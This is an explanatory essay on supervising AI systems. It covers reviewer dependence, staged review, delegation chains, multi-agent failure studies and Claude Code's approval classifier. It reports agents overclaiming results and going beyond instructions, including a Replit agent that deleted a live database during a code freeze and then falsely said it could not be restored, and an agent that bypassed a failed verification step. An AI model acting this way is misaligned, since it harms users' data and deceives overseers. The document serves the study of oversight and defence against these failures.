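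A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a face recognition system produces 1,000 false matches, two reviewers must both confirm a match before it is accepted, and each reviewer working alone wrongly confirms 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 false matches get through. With what THERP calls high dependence, the second reviewer repeats 55% of the first one's mistakes, and 55 get through. Some dependence is likely even if the reviewers never speak, because the software selects faces that look alike, and a close resemblance can mislead both of them. Giving the second reviewer other evidence, such as where the person was that day, would help more than showing the same two photographs again.

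The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems, including biometric identification systems, apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these systems. Articles 14 and 26 therefore apply to providers and deployers in December 2026 only if no such postponement has become law. Even under the original timetable, many systems already in use by August 2026 are exempt until their design changes significantly.

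### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also change how closely it supervises a system as evidence about the system accumulates. Suppose a regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians check its work in three stages.

| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can prevent |
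|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The wrong prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Further harm to that patient |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Further harm to sampled patients, and repeated errors |

Ending advance approval after the 100th patient spares the physician from approving thousands of nearly identical prescriptions, a task in which attention would probably fade. It also makes clear when the physician's duty changes. From then on, nobody checks the AI's decision before the prescription is issued, so a physician who reviews a case late cannot undo any treatment the patient has already used.

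The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 500, there is an 82% chance that it will not appear among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance that it will not appear among the first 500. Even if physicians catch every error they see, a clean record over 500 patients is good evidence only that errors affect fewer than about 0.6% of patients. That error rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

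Sampling can find a persistent fault, but slowly. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have about an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in any given week, so the fault would go unseen for five or six weeks on average. A larger sample would find it sooner, and so would concentrating on unusual patients, provided the physician also checks some ordinary ones.

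The thresholds are based on numbers of patients, but the evidence from those patients applies only to the version of the software that treated them. If the developer substantially changes the AI after the 500th patient, it would be sensible to return to approving every prescription for a while. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an update meant to prevent it, and a weekly sample might take a month or more to reveal a similar failure in the AI's prescribing.

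## Delegating work to AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that receives a goal and then runs commands, edits files or sends messages until it judges that it has met the goal. It can also give parts of the work to other agents, called sub-agents. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it is harder to supervise than an AI that picks acne treatments from a short list, which makes one decision per patient that a physician can check.

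*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes several entries in the company's log of incidents involving its own agents. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

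The user was still responsible for the outcome after delegating the task, so they needed some way to find out what the agent was about to do.

### What a chain of delegation can lose

When a person delegates work to an agent, and that agent delegates some of it to a sub-agent, each handoff has to include the goal and its limits, and each agent has to return a record of what was done.

The goal can change because the agent receives the person's words and has to guess their purpose. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

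Limits are easier to lose than goals, because a sub-agent has no way to detect a missing limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message. As Anthropic points out, every task therefore looks fully authorised to the sub-agent, including tasks the user never asked for. Boeing's inspectors had a similar problem when the record of a door plug's removal was missing, so the plug appeared untouched.

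If each link in a chain of agents passes on a limit, such as "don't touch the shared files", 95% of the time, the limit survives four links with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The losses no longer compound if the software attaches the person's original words to every agent's task, but each sub-agent then has more to read and must work out which limits apply to its part.

An agent can give an inaccurate report of its work to the person who delegated it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines AI models' attempts at 100 research tasks and lists the failures in each attempt. Claude Sonnet 5's attempts received the label "Overclaim" on 77 tasks and a label for discrepancies in the implementation on 74. Someone who read only the agent's conclusions would often have thought the work was better than it was.

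### How teams of agents fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 logs of complete runs from seven systems in which several agents work together. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance. Depending on the system, 41% to 87% of tasks failed.

Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and named the failures they saw without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then separately labelled the same small sets of traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. By the last rounds their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model labelled the full collection. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were also in the experts' labels.

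The resulting taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of all failures | Examples, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); disobeying the task's specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); withholding information (0.85%) |
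| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 14 shares add up to 100% because each is a share of all failures, not the share of runs that had that failure. A run can have several failures, and one can cause another. One run, for example, contained both withheld information and repeated steps. An agent working with a phone app did not tell its supervising agent what format the usernames had to take. The supervising agent didn't ask, and kept trying to log in with usernames in the wrong format.

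The very low figure for withheld information needs some caution, because the judge can apply that label only if it recognises that one agent knew something another needed. Cemri and colleagues note that ignored messages and lost context can look the same from outside. This judge makes so many mistakes that a share below 1% shows little more than that it rarely applied the label.

Verification often failed because the checks were too easy to pass. In one system, agents wrote a chess program and other agents confirmed that it compiled. None of them tested it against the rules of chess, and it didn't work properly.

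Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't fix these failures, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. But their data come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

### What has changed with newer models

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 kinds of failure, compared with 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of its traces, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

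Repetition was mostly harmless in this work. It appeared in more than 90% of the successful runs by a third model, Kimi K2, because an agent may need to read the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure. Sebin and colleagues report a 52% increase in such errors in Gemini's failed runs compared with its successful ones.

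Stronger models on other tasks show the same weakness. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick the main cause of each failed run on a set of command-line tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and two Chinese models, verification problems were the main cause of 47% to 60% of failures, and repeated steps were the main cause of at most 7%. Claude tended to check too superficially, while GPT more often skipped the check or got it wrong. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained still got stuck in loops, which caused 23% of its failures.

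Newer models seem to repeat themselves less, and failing to check the result has become their main weakness. The size of the change is uncertain because Hua and colleagues counted one cause per failed run, whereas Cemri and colleagues counted every failure they found. Both newer studies also covered mainly single agents using tools, so they provide little evidence about withheld information.

Working with other agents brings back some of the old repetition. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that share computer tasks, limited each run to 20 steps. Gemini 3.7 Flash ran out of steps on 41% of tasks and spent 3.3% of its actions asking for other agents' status. Gemini 3.1 Pro delegated work and then waited too long for it. In both cases, the delegating agent lacked a good way to check on the work.

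Sometimes it is better not to divide the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as a team, at much lower cost. It also points out that designers can't use MAST to predict which of the 14 failures a planned system is likely to have.

### Finished work that nobody has accepted

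Companies can add agents much faster than they can add people able to judge the agents' work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) builds a theory of software teams around this imbalance. The theory distinguishes the people and agents who carry out a change from those with the authority to accept its remaining risks.

The paper's running example is a shop whose order system marks every closed order "cancelled". The shop wants a new label, "expired", for orders that closed because the payment never came. Agents can quickly make this change in the payment service, the customers' app and the sales reports. But somebody has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after its order has expired.

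In Wang and Liu's scheme, a change starts as a candidate. It becomes eligible when its purpose is clear, the evidence for it is adequate and a valid route to acceptance exists. It enters the official version only when everyone whose agreement is required has accepted it. If one manager answers for orders and another for payments,

accepted = eligible AND orders manager accepts AND payments manager accepts.

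Agents may therefore finish their work long before anyone has accepted responsibility for the result. A list of agents' tasks would look the same in all three of these situations:

| Situation | Agents have finished | Someone has authority to accept the payment risk | That person has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orphaned | Yes | No | No |

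A reminder can resolve the second situation but not the third. Wang and Liu use "responsibility orphan" for a duty whose holder has left without a valid successor. This happened at the veterans' hospitals when scan results went to a trainee who had moved on. An agent keeps working after the person leaves, so changes can keep accumulating for an absent manager.

Wang and Liu propose a surprise test to find out whether a successor could cope. A qualified outsider would have to identify the current version, stop the agents, restore the service and take over responsibility. A separate test would make the manager temporarily unavailable to check whether the system blocks risky changes and waits safely.

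Another of Wang and Liu's failure types is false independence, in which reviewers share blind spots. If the description of the order change never mentions late payments, the agent that writes the code, the one that writes the tests and the one that reviews both may all overlook them. Using a different company's model for the review doesn't help if that model reads the same incomplete description. Wang and Liu therefore distinguish independence of method, information, criteria and responsibility. THERP tries to quantify this kind of dependence for people, but nobody has yet established how large it is for agents in each of these four respects.

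Agents can also work from different versions of a decision. One agent may use a new meaning of "cancelled" while another still uses the old one, and the code each writes can pass its own tests. When a decision changes, each agent whose task relied on it has to continue, update its information, repeat its checks or stop.

All of this is theory, and the shop is an invented example. Wang and Liu say which results would count against their theory, such as finding that the number of separate authorities predicts nothing once team size is taken into account. Joint acceptance also has a drawback. If a change needs three managers to accept it and each is available on 90% of days, all three are available on only 73%.

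### Flaws waiting for a repair

The same gap between doing work and accepting it can appear in computer security if an AI finds flaws faster than the software's maintainers can repair them. For example, if a company's record of the flaws its AI has found lists 200 as fixed and another 4,800 as reported to maintainers, only 4% are marked as fixed.

That percentage would show where the queue had formed. It would not measure the maintainers' diligence, because some reports might be recent and a maintainer might repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. As with the doubtful ballots in Scotland, the queue grows whenever work arrives faster than people can deal with it, so an AI that finds flaws faster only lengthens the queue.

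"Reported" also describes only what the sender has done, not whether a maintainer has read the report, agreed that the flaw is real or taken on the repair. A separate ledger entry for acceptance would distinguish flaws that someone is fixing from flaws that nobody has looked at. Sending a proposed repair with each report would save the maintainer some work, but the maintainer would still have to check that it did not break anything else.

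### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the technology investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent not to make changes without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent ran the destructive command anyway. It then told him he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

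Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that Replit's software didn't enforce, so it depended on the agent's compliance. Replit let the agent reach live data while it was still developing a program, so the customer had to supervise the agent to keep development work away from that data. Each side's protection worked only if the other's did. Replit had a backup, but the agent's false report could have persuaded a less persistent customer not to use it.

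Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

### What permission requests show about attention

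A more common safeguard is to have the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests by an earlier count, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate alone is almost no evidence of how attentive users are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to consider, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

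The 97% also excludes commands that users had exempted from review. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

To measure attention directly, researchers need requests whose right answer they know. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks, and the software replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

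This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%. It probably exaggerates the problem, though, because the testers were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make an automatic alternative the default.

That alternative, called auto mode, uses a separate AI classifier to approve or block actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

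| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Having a person review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone would have had to answer all those requests.

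The classifier does worse on real cases. It missed 17% of the 52 actions in Anthropic's earlier test in which an agent had really gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without agreeing to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot influence it to approve an action. In tests, the classifier did worse when it could see them.

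Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. To follow this advice, users have to notice when such a change is coming, even though the software no longer prompts them about each one.

### Remedies and the tests of them

The best-tested remedies are giving one agent the final say and checking the finished work against the purpose of the task. Cemri and colleagues tried both on ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. The agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Letting only the chief executive end discussions raised the rate of successful tasks by 9.4%. Adding the check raised it by 15.6%. The underlying model was the same, so the gains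 came from how the work was organised, but many tasks still failed.

Explicit acceptance can be partly automated. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules that check every handover between agents, for example to confirm that all required fields are present. Such a rule would catch a missing username format if the designer had made it a required field, but not a false entry or a limit that nobody had thought to include. *Maat* matches its rules to the failures in MAST in theory and does not claim to solve all of them.

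Wang and Liu propose that every delegated task have a stated goal, context, scope, permissions, budget, acceptance test, stopping conditions and handover arrangements. A sub-agent could also restate its limits before starting, a practice borrowed from I-PASS, so that software could compare them with the person's original request. A receipt with only the words "task accepted" would not show that a limit had been omitted.

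Making an action safe to repeat doesn't help when the action is wrong. Deleting a branch twice has the same effect as deleting it once, and the first deletion does the harm. Designers need to provide a way to undo destructive actions, such as a delay before a deletion becomes final.

An agent that is allowed to stop may not do so. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), seven models were handling a cancellation when a verification step failed. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped because of the failure. Claude Opus 4.7 found another way to verify the request and went ahead, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled without verifying anything. One case isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but the newer models were not more cautious in this one.

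It is safer to put some stopping rules outside the agent. Claude Code in auto mode hands control back to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if no user is there. Sebin and colleagues recommend that software detect loops, and that an agent diagnosing a fault not be allowed to finish until it has outside evidence, such as a cleared alarm. A sudden stop can leave a job half done, so whoever takes over needs a record of the completed steps.

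### Examining the decisions before building the system

Designers can look for many of these failures before there is a working agent to test. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give a method for doing so. It treats the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes the situation, interprets it, decides and acts. The loops can run at very different speeds. The analyst works through five steps:

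1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark each point where one party's action becomes something the other observes.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues suggest considering two things at each point. The first is whether people will use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second is the output itself, including whether it is accurate, whether a small change in the input can alter it greatly, and whether it shows how uncertain it is.

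An example applies the method to an invented AI that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. It draws on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency land earlier. The AI recommends a new order, which the controller has to understand. The recommendation might keep changing, or take too long to understand.

A controller who cannot understand an AI's recommendation may make the mistake of following it anyway, or may learn to ignore the AI even when it is right. The incomprehensible recommendation may come from data at the edge of what the designers planned for, a cause that more training for controllers would not correct.

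The method prompts useful questions, but the paper tests it only on the invented airport. Larwood and colleagues leave the tracing step largely to the analyst's judgement, and list time as a subject for future work. Time matters a great deal when an agent can issue 50 requests while a person is still thinking about the first. The researchers also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept the machine's advice. Claude Code's 97% shows why that would not be enough by itself. The designers would also have to plant bad advice in a safe test and count how often people refuse it.
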